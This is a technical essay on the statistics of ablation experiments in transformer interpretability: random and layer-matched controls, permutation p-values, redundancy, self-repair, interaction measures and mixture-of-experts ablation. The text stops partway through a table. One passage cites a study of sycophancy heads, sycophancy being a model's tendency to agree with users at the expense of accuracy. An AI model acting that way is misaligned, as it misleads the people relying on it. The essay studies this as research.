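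A layer-matched control draws the same number of heads at random from each layer as the tested set contains, so that the two sets don't differ in which layers they come from. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used one to test "receiver heads", which focus their attention on a few earlier sentences of a model's reasoning and are more common in late layers. The model had 1,920 heads and solved 64.1% of a set of 32 maths problems.

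| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Other heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, while removing the same number of control heads lowered it by 26.8. About three quarters of the loss was therefore not specific to receiver heads. The remaining 9.6 points were statistically significant (p = 0.02), but matching was difficult at this size because receiver heads made up the majority of some late layers, leaving too few others to draw from. In those layers, the control used the heads with the lowest receiver scores, including some that were also in the tested set.

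Selected heads sometimes lose nearly all their advantage over random ones when the random heads are drawn from the same layers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for heads that let words in a picture mislead a model about the object shown. In a test on a vision-language model, ablating the selected heads raised accuracy by about one point. On two of three test sets, ablating random heads from the same layers gave the same number of correct answers to within 5 of 3,166 questions. On the hardest set, ablating the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers than ablating the random ones. The paper used only one random draw per set and does not claim that its selection is better here.

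Properties other than layer are also worth matching. In *Borrowed Geometry*, a 2026 paper on the model Gemma 4 31B, removing one head in layer 26 did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly large activations. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the paper matched the controls on the size of the output projection. A head with large projection weights can change the residual stream more, so its apparent importance may come from the size of that change. But if a head matters *because* it makes large changes, matching on projection size hides part of what the experimenter wanted to measure, so I would report both ratios.

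Removing the lowest-ranked heads first tests whether low scores mark dispensable heads. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to maths questions to score heads by how far they combine information rather than preserve it. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first and least when they removed the preserving heads first. Random removal had an intermediate effect, as expected if the score tracks importance along its whole range. But in Qwen3-8B, their main example, the combining heads cluster in the middle layers and the preserving heads in the outer ones. If Gemma has a similar layout, a ranking based on depth alone might produce the same pattern.

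In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared the effects of removing two kinds of heads. Some heads respond to the relation in a sentence (whether the painting is north or south of Ali), and others to its content (whether it is a painting or a mountain). They measured how well a model's answers correlated with human accuracy on the same questions. In Gemma-4-12B, removing content-sensitive heads weakened the correlation quickly, while removing relation-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random heads did.

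The two rankings are the same ranking read from opposite ends, because each score is the other with its sign reversed. Depth is also a problem, since the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers. Studdiford and Lupyan describe a random control that draws *k* heads from outside both top-*k* sets, for *k* up to half of the model's heads, but once *k* exceeds a third of the heads, fewer than *k* remain to draw from.

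### Five rankings in seventeen models

Pinier and colleagues asked whether the heads that resemble human brain activity are the ones a model needs. They compared five rankings of heads, three based on different ideas about what makes a head interesting and two based on opposite attention patterns. They tested 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on completing abstract patterns. For example, the word that comes after "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". Each prompt contained three solved examples and four answer options, and an answer counted as right only if the correct word was the model's top-ranked next token.

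They gave every head a score of each kind:

- **Patching:** how much the head's normal output would raise the probability of the right answer in a prompt with a scrambled pattern, estimated from gradients.
- **Concept:** how similar the head's outputs are for items with the same pattern, across different words, symbols and answer formats.
- **Brain:** how well the head's similarities and differences between the eight patterns match those in human EEG recordings.
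- **Repetition:** how closely its attention follows a template that emphasises repeated symbols.
- **Novelty:** how closely its attention follows a template that emphasises the symbol that occurs only once.

They then zeroed heads in the order of each ranking and subtracted the average accuracy under five random orders from the resulting accuracy. The table gives the largest extra loss in accuracy on the difference curve, averaged over all the models.

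| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | at most 0.3 points | any |

Removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores from Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level of guessing among the four options. The brain ranking barely overlapped with the patching ranking, and the rank correlation between brain and patching scores averaged 0.017 across the models.

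The strangest result was that removing heads in order of novelty did less damage than removing them at random. With 30% of heads removed, models scored 14 points higher under novelty-ranked removal than under random removal. After 800 removals, Llama-3.1-70B still got 63.5% right, while the median under random removal was below 50%. On seven of eight further tasks, novelty-ranked removal did less damage than the random median, and on the eighth its result fell within the random range.

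The novelty heads are not an artefact of the scoring, however. When Pinier and colleagues grouped each model's 20 most brain-like heads by attention, without using the templates, they found a novelty-like group in all 17 models. The attention of novelty heads also correlated with where people looked in the patterns, at 0.37 on average. In five of the eight patterns, these heads attend to the symbol that is the correct answer, but the model seems to make little use of the information from these heads. A ranking can thus identify a real and repeatable property of heads without showing which heads the model needs.

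How little is less certain, because the five random orders matched the number of heads and not their layers. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge this, and a smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that it matters. In Llama-3.1-70B, they removed 130 repetition heads from layers 16 to 35 and lost 5.5 points of accuracy. They then removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers and lost 15 points. That is the opposite of the order in the table. (The match was loose: 103 of the novelty heads had to come from a neighbouring layer, typically three layers away.)

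In the same experiment, the researchers also removed random sets of only 25 heads that fit neither template, with the same spread over layers. This lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average. It also lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.059 for removing the 130 repetition heads. Per head, repetition heads therefore look less important than other heads in the same layers, even though removing them does more harm than uniform random removal. One possible explanation is that they are in layers where removing almost any head is harmful. The experiment covered one model and five random sets, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

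The patching result is harder to explain by depth. Removing the top 125 heads in that ranking caused a drop of more than 46 points, about three times the drop from removing 130 novelty heads in the middle layers. A layer-matched control would still be needed to determine how much of the 43-point average gap is due to the heads themselves.

### Five heads against a thousand random sets

Huang compared the five heads chosen for the copying task with both kinds of random control, using 1,000 draws for each. The uniform control drew five heads from all 144. The layer-matched control replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. The table shows the average loss in nats on held-out examples and the range containing the middle 90% of the random draws.

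| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Uniform random | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched random | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

Layer matching makes little difference to the conclusion here. It could have mattered because three of the five selected heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layer and one is in the second, so the selected heads might just have been in a fragile part of the network.

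The 0.412 nats is an average over five separate removals, each with the other four heads in place, so it does not measure the effect of removing all five together and does not belong on a cumulative curve. Measuring heads separately meant that the controls needed almost no extra computation. Huang had already measured each head once, so a random set needed only the average of five stored numbers. A control for joint removal would need a new run of the model for every set, because when heads compensate for one another, removing them together can have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

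Beating random heads is also a fairly weak test for heads picked from the top of a stable ranking. The stricter comparison with arithmetic gave p = 0.078 in GPT-2 small and p = 0.274 in the larger rerun, which used 500 examples per task instead of 200. Huang had committed in advance to reporting the rerun, in which the heads kept their advantage over random heads. If the heads did have a special role in copying, more data should normally have strengthened the evidence.

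### How many random draws are enough

These p-values come from counting. If $b$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the selected set itself. If the ranking were no better than chance, the selected set would be another random set, and each of the $B+1$ sets would be equally likely to do the most damage. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and its conditions. Huang's p-value of 0.078 corresponds to 77 of 1,000 random sets doing at least as much damage as the selected set, since 78/1,001 ≈ 0.078.

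The p-value should be calculated as $(b+1)/(B+1)$, which is never smaller than $1/(B+1)$. Using $b/B$ would give zero when no random set matches the selected one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against this because a limited sample of random draws cannot show that a result is impossible by chance.

| Random draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
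| 5 | 0.167 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

With five random orders, the p-value for a single model can't be lower than 1/6, however large the gap between ranked and random removal. If the experimenter would have reported a surprise in either direction, as with the novelty heads, the minimum is 1/3.

Pinier and colleagues tested 17 models. In every one, removing components in the order given by patching did more damage than removing them in random order, averaged over the first 30% of removals. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent result, but many of the models are closely related, so they don't amount to 17 independent tests. Adding more models also can't correct a bias present in every comparison, such as the use of random orders that ignore depth.

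Using only a few random draws can mislead even when no formal test is run. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, steered audio language models towards a chosen speaker in a recording by changing the attention of selected heads. Steering differs from ablation but needs the same controls. In Ultravox, steering one set of 29 selected heads succeeded on 38.3% of trials, while five layer-matched random sets of the same size ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. A study with only one random set as a control could have found the selected heads far better or far worse than random.

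In another model, Qwen2-Audio, removing five random sets of 34 heads gave results between 13.3% and 15.8%. Removing larger sets narrowed the spread in Ultravox but widened it in Qwen2-Audio, so an experimenter can't tell in advance how many random sets to test.

A common way to compute an error bar is to resample the test questions many times and measure how much the result varies. Das points out that this measures the wrong kind of variation when one side of the comparison is a random set of heads. The score also depends on which heads are drawn, and that variation can only be measured by drawing more sets. One random set scored 65.0% and another scored 0.8%. If only the first had been drawn, resampling its 120 trials would have given an interval of very roughly 9 points either way, which is far too narrow to include the second.

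### Reading a whole curve

Each point on a cumulative curve includes all the earlier removals, so the points are not separate experiments. Pinier and colleagues used five random orders and followed each from start to finish. In each order, the 800 heads missing at one point include all 500 missing at an earlier point, whereas two independent random draws of those sizes from 5,120 heads would share only about 78 on average. If a random order removes a critical head early, its curve is low from then on.

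If each head's removal cost a fixed amount, whatever else was missing, the correlation between the damage after $k_1$ removals and after $k_2$ removals in the same random order would be

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{k_1\,(N-k_2)}{k_2\,(N-k_1)}},\qquad k_1<k_2$$

where $N$ is the number of heads. For 500 and 800 removals out of 5,120, this gives 0.76. Real effects don't simply add up, so the true figure will differ, but neighbouring points clearly repeat much of the same information. A ranked curve that stays below five random ones at ten successive points has not passed ten independent tests.

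Studdiford and Lupyan drew new random heads at every size, so the random averages at different sizes are independent. The ranked curve is still cumulative, so the differences between the two curves remain correlated across sizes. Complete random orders are arguably a better control for judging a whole curve because they accumulate damage in the same way as the ranked order, but the experimenter has to count each order as one observation.

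The simplest way to compare the curves is to reduce each one to a summary statistic chosen beforehand, such as its average over the first 30% of removals, and apply the counting formula to those values. The result does not show where the curves separate.

Statisticians who study patterns of points in space have dealt with the same problem, because they often check whether an observed curve leaves a band drawn around simulated curves. *Some recent developments in statistics for spatial point patterns* (2016) explains that a band built separately at each position is valid only for a position fixed in advance. Someone who scans the whole curve has many chances to find an exit. A *global* envelope is a band wide enough to keep the chance of an exit anywhere along the curve at, say, 5%. *Global envelope tests for spatial processes* (2013) notes that this works for any kind of curve, and *GET*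 (2019) provides software for it.

For ablation curves, one version of the test takes only a few lines of code. It averages all the curves, ranked and random together, and finds the largest distance by which each curve falls below that average. The p-value comes from the same formula as before, using the number of random curves whose distance is at least as large as the ranked curve's. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random orders. With 200 questions and the 16 removal sizes that Pinier and colleagues used up to 30% of Llama-3.1-70B, those 19 orders require about 61,000 short prompts.

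## When other components cover for the one removed

When heads are removed in random order, the first removals often do little damage, so the curve starts nearly flat. Some of those heads may do nothing. Others are redundant, meaning that another component already does the same work. Later components also sometimes change their output after a removal and offset part of the damage, which researchers call compensation or self-repair. Because of redundancy and self-repair, removing one head can do much less damage than its role in the intact model would suggest.

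### Either head is enough

In a version of the either-or circuit with two heads, A and B, either head is enough to produce the right answer. Removing one has no effect, but the model fails if both are removed. An experimenter who tests heads one at a time would give each a score of zero and might conclude that both could be removed safely.

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives a fairer score. It measures how much damage each head's removal adds, averaged over every possible order of removal. If A is removed first, its removal adds 0 and B's then adds 1. If B is removed first, these values are swapped. Each head therefore scores one half.

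Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, writes the same value as a sum over all the groups $\mathcal{B}$ that contain head $i$:

$$\eta_i=\sum_{\mathcal{B}:\,i\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{\Delta(\mathcal{B})}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

Here $\Delta(\mathcal{B})$ is the part of group $\mathcal{B}$'s score that its smaller subgroups don't account for. The model scores 1 with only head A working, so $\Delta(\{A\})=1$, and likewise $\Delta(\{B\})=1$. It still scores 1 with both working, so $\Delta(\{A,B\})=1-1-1=-1$. Head A's value is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

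The half is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it doesn't predict the result of any removal, which has either no effect or the full effect. Computing it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 4,096 subsets, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Removing heads in random orders gives an estimate, so an experimenter who has already run random controls one head at a time has some of the data.

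Bouchaffra's approximation keeps only single heads and pairs, and replaces the model's score with the entropy of where the heads attend. Heads then count as redundant if they share information, whether or not removing one would hurt the model's performance much. The pair formula also has the opposite sign from the general formula it comes from, so two heads that attend to the same places raise each other's importance instead of lowering it.

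### Why random curves start flat

If an experimenter removes $k$ of $N$ heads at random, the chance of hitting both A and B is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}\approx f^2,\qquad f=\frac{k}{N}$$

That is about 6% when a quarter of the heads are gone and 25% when half are gone. With three interchangeable heads, the chance is roughly $f^3$, or 1.6% and 12.5%. A model built entirely from such pairs would keep about 94% of its functions after losing a random quarter of its heads, and the curve would then get steeper as more and more heads lost their partners. (The same arithmetic would apply to interchangeable experts if the router didn't also redirect their tokens.)

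Redundancy may also explain why Michel and colleagues got worse results when they ranked heads by how much damage removing each one alone caused. That ranking puts two heads that cover for each other near the bottom, so anyone who removes the lowest-ranked heads first will soon remove both.

This compensation can also distort the comparison between ranked and random removal. For example, a model might have 200 heads in 100 pairs, where each pair has a different, equally important function that either head can perform alone. Removing 20 heads at random would break about one function on average, while removing the top 20 from a ranking that happens to list partners next to each other would break ten. The ranked heads would look ten times as important as random ones, even though all the heads matter equally.

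Any score that gives similar heads similar values could have this effect, including one based on attention patterns. Matching layers wouldn't remove it, because a random draw from the same layers still separates most pairs of similar heads. A better control would use random groups whose heads resemble each other as much as the tested heads do.

### When later components change their output

In the either-or example, B does the same thing whether A is present or not. Compensation differs because a later component's contribution changes after the removal. To detect it, researchers compare two measurements. The direct effect is how much the head's own output changes the logit of a chosen token, with every other component held at its normal value. The total effect is the change in that logit when later layers are free to respond, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda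 (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, take the difference:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network compensated by $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

That 0.3 can arise in two ways, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates with a toy model. A later component may take over the missing work, or it may already have been cancelling part of the head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone. The paper calls this cancelling "erasure".

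| | Head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, intact | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takeover, head removed | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Erasure, intact | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Erasure, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit drops by 0.2 in both cases. In the takeover case, the head added 0.5 in the intact model, so the ablation understates its contribution. In the erasure case, the head and its eraser together added only 0.2, so the ablation result is accurate and the direct effect overstates the head's contribution.

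### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed compensation in the task with Anna and Tom. Rushing and Nanda recount that when Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads of GPT-2 small, other heads in later layers began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers. On a wider range of text, the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names when an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Perhaps both kinds of head respond to the same cue, which the name movers usually remove before it reaches the backups.

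Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would teach the network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts. They measured how much every layer contributed directly to the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, before and after the replacement.

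For most layers, ablation lowered the top-ranked token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lost some of their input. In one example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward blocks that normally lower that token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

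Much of the Hydra effect seems to come from later blocks erasing less, rather than from other layers taking over the removed layer's work. The response tracked the size of the loss most closely when layer 23 of 32 was removed, with the loss explaining 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of that response came from feed-forward blocks erasing less. Attention played a larger part when the removed layer came earlier. These experiments removed whole layers on one type of prompt, so they can't show how a model responds to losing a single head in ordinary text.

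### Single heads in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied this kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, in several families of models. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens. A head tends to matter on only a few tokens, so they averaged the self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

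Many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect, so the rest of the network was making up for part of the loss. How much it made up varied a lot between heads, and just as much between tokens for the same head. The network restored almost nothing on some tokens, but on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token had a higher logit than in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule was likely to explain all of this.

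Some of the repair has nothing to do with other heads or feed-forward blocks. It showed up even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and the feed-forward block run side by side and nothing comes after the head except the final layer normalisation. This step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

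$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 to it. If $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$, the rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

How often removing a head shortens the residual stream depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, removal shortened the stream on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

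Rushing and Nanda say that normalisation accounts for "around 30%" of the repair, but they calculated this figure as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

Within the feed-forward blocks, a few neurons accounted for much of the change. After one head was removed from Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final block, offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons were also examples of erasure, because they had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less once the head was gone.

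These figures have the same selection problem as top-ranked heads scored on a single set of data. The largest of 11,008 changes, picked separately for each token, is bound to be large. Rushing and Nanda note that the top neurons' shares can add up to more than 100%, because many other neurons shift in the opposite direction. The helpful neurons also differed from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where the final block repaired most.

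They tentatively suggest that this happens because the residual stream holds a rough estimate that each layer refines. On this view, the first head capable of a job does it, and the next capable head does it only if it is still undone. The backup name movers fit this idea well, but induction heads fit it badly, since models don't appear to compensate for losing them.

### Opposition that was there before the removal

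Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that certain later components in the intact model oppose an earlier component's signal in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal ends this opposition. A single ablation shows the effect of only one change in signal strength, so it can't distinguish this explanation from a backup that switches on. They therefore varied the strength of the signal.

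They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answer words. In each model, they found that one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the score.

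If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, then setting it to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

This puts the replacement values of ordinary ablation on a common scale. The experimenter doesn't choose the resulting doses, and some of them don't remove the signal. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. For the false statement, the same zero is a dose of 2, which doubles the normal signal without reversing it. Replacing the activation with a mean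 of 4 gives both statements a dose of 0, as intended. But for another pair, with activations of 4.5 and 4.3, that mean gives the first statement a dose of −4.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later unit $r$, usually a single neuron, contributed to the score at each dose. They replaced its activity with the value it would have on the partner statement, at a matching dose, and recorded how far the score fell. Their claim is that the contribution follows a straight line:

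$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. The paper calls the unit a counterweight if the slope is negative, because it opposes the core, and a relay if the slope is positive, because it passes the signal on.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it contributed −2.1 in the intact model, adding together its effects on true and false statements. At a dose of −1, it contributed +1.1. At that dose the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so a neuron that always pushes against the core will push towards the right one. The change of sign therefore need not mean that the neuron has started compensating for the core.

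The researchers selected units to test whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. A reliable slope doesn't prove that the relation is a straight line, because a unit that switched on halfway would have one too. But lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the held-out doses of ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The share of variance explained was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. These results count against a sharp switch, though other smooth curves could fit equally well.

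The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law doesn't cover the extreme doses that zero ablation can produce. The evidence for the law also comes mainly from one task and one answer token, with units chosen for their vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues also checked the law on the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

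They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effects they audited. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 30%, because the two percentages have different denominators, and replacing a neuron's value with another natural one needn't shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

A straight line doesn't quite settle whether a unit erases the signal or takes over for it. A unit with an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 fits a straight line exactly, yet it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, just as a dormant backup would. Several of the Llama units do contribute almost nothing in the intact model (a dose of 1). A clearly negative contribution in the intact model identifies erasure, and the main counterweight in each of the four models has one, from −0.10 in Llama to −5.7 in Qwen. The case for erasure is strong for those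 units. The rest respond steadily to the core, which is consistent with either erasure or takeover.

### Reporting direct and total effects together

For a head in a late layer, the easiest precaution is to report its direct effect next to its total effect. If the direct effect is much larger, the experimenter can compare what later components contribute in the intact and ablated runs. A negative contribution that disappears when the head is ablated suggests that the later component was erasing the head's output, while a contribution that rises from near zero suggests that the component took over the head's role.

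The comparison gives little information about early heads. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because their output mostly feeds into other layers. If removing such a head breaks the components that depend on it, the formula for self-repair gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can also happen in the same run and hide each other.

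Holding the normalisation factor at its value from the intact run removes that part of the repair from the total effect. Rushing and Nanda recommend this, or at least avoiding zero ablation. They are not very concerned about repair when the goal is only to find which heads matter. A few heads tend to have much larger effects than the rest, and these still stand out after partial repair. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

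### Comparing a joint removal with the sum of its parts

Direct effects can't expose every redundant pair, because in the either-or case nothing about B changes when A goes. Removing both heads can. If $D$ is the damage from a removal, the interaction between two heads is

$$D(A,B)-D(A)-D(B)$$

For the either-or pair, this is $1-0-0=1$. If both heads are necessary, it is $1-1-1=-1$. A result of zero means that the separate effects sum to the joint effect.

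Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) made such comparisons in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They had Gemma-2-9B-it play different agreeable characters in 948 situations, and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without certain heads. These are their results for six pairs, with the model playing a warm character who wants harmony. L22H9 stands for head 9 in layer 22.

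| Pair | Joint KL (nats) | Sum of single KLs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |

If two heads can stand in for each other, removing one does little damage but removing both does a lot, so their joint effect is greater than the sum of their individual effects. Jain and colleagues therefore have the labels backwards for damage from removal when they describe the pairs above the sum as synergistic and those below it as redundant, with interchangeable heads.

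The low ratios must have another cause. The single effects of L22H10 and L22H11 add up to 0.019, so at least one of them is 0.0095 or more. Removing both heads had an effect of only 0.004, less than removing that one head alone. If the model needed both heads to work, removing both would do as much damage as removing either one, not less. Most likely the two removals shift the probabilities in opposite directions and partly cancel.

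The high ratios are less telling than they look, too, because small KL divergences grow with the square of the change in logits. If two removals each raise the logit of the same token by the same small amount, removing both heads doubles the change and roughly quadruples the KL divergence. That is twice the sum of the single effects, although neither head has any influence on the other. For small changes $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ in the logits,

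$$\text{KL}_{AB}\approx\text{KL}_A+\text{KL}_B+\delta_A^{\top}F\,\delta_B$$

where $F$ is now the Fisher information for the logits. The last term only records whether the two changes point the same way. Without any interaction, the ratio for a pair can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, and for ten heads anywhere from 0 to 10. All six pairs in the table fall inside that range. So does the largest excess that Jain and colleagues found for a group of ten heads, a joint KL of 0.052 nats against a sum of 0.035 with the model playing a flatterer.

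A signed measure, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, avoids most of this problem. If two heads don't affect each other, removing both should change that difference by the sum of their separate effects, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. A much larger drop would be evidence that the heads cover for each other.

The number of combinations is a harder problem. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. If any one of three heads is enough, removing only two of them won't reveal that they matter. One way to reduce the number of tests is to remove the heads already known to matter, then measure how much each further removal changes the model's output. Ahmad and colleagues mention that Gong and colleagues look for backup components like this.

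### Learning a gate for every head

Another option is to let an optimiser search through the combinations. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust all the gates at once to make the correct text as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\beta\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

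The function $\sigma^{-1}$ rises with the gate's value, and the researchers limit it so that the first term dominates. They fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a positive $\beta$, which pushes every gate towards 1, and once with a negative $\beta$, which pushes every gate towards 0. Gates that don't affect the task move in the direction they are pushed, and the others resist.

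| Role of the head | Gate when nudged towards 1 | Gate when nudged towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

The method fits only one number per head, which takes minutes even in models with billions of parameters. It also detects the either-or pair, which single removals miss. When the gates are nudged towards 0, one of the pair's two gates can close without hurting performance, but then the other has to stay open. The head that stays open counts as facilitating and its partner as irrelevant. Which is which may depend on where the fit started, in which case a single fit would be misleading about both heads.

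Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with ten random seeds for each task in four Llama 3 models. The table shows the share of heads classified as facilitating, with the range across the four models.

| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

About 26% of heads were facilitating on the syntax task overall. If every head had kept the same role in every fit, both columns would show 26%. If each head had instead had an independent 26% chance of being facilitating in each fit, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once and almost none every time. The syntax results are closer to the second pattern.

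Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each enough for the task. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting, for instance from gates that settle close to the 0.5 threshold. To rule this out, an experimenter could take the sets from two fits and check that each set does the task when the heads found only in the other are switched off. Heads seem less able to substitute for one another in mathematics, where 38% of the smallest model's heads were facilitating in every fit.

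## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have an extra way to compensate for a missing component, because the router can send a token to another expert. Whether it does depends on how the experimenter removes the expert.

### An expert works on only some tokens

A head contributes at every position in a text. An expert contributes only at the tokens that the router sends to it: on average one token in eight in OLMoE-1B-7B, and one in sixteen in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An average over a whole text therefore dilutes what an expert does. If $f_e$ is the share of tokens on which expert $e$ is active, and $\Delta\mathcal{L}_e$ is the rise in loss when its output is missing, the average damage per token is roughly

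$$\bar{D}_e = f_e\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\mathcal{L}_e \mid e\text{ active}\right]$$

An expert that is active on 5% of tokens and saves 0.1 nats on each saves 0.005 nats per token when averaged over all tokens. The average would be the same for an expert that is active on half of all tokens and saves 0.01 nats on each.

The formula is approximate because later tokens attend to earlier ones, so removing an expert at one token can change predictions at tokens that the expert never processed.

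Shared experts, unlike routed experts, are always active, so an experimenter can zero or replace their output but can't redirect their tokens. When an experimenter removes a routed expert, the shared experts in its layer keep running, which may reduce the damage.

### One token, four ablations

*DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what happens to a removed expert's parameters from what happens to its routing slot, the entry through which the router scores and selects it. Different choices about the parameters and the slot can produce very different ablations.

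Suppose a router gives experts A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer runs two experts per token. If the layer applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, A gets a weight of 0.73 and B gets 0.27. Suppose also that A outputs 10, B outputs 4, and C would output 6 if it ran. The experimenter wants to remove A.

| Treatment of A | Weights in use | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
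| Intact | A 0.73, B 0.27 | 8.4 |
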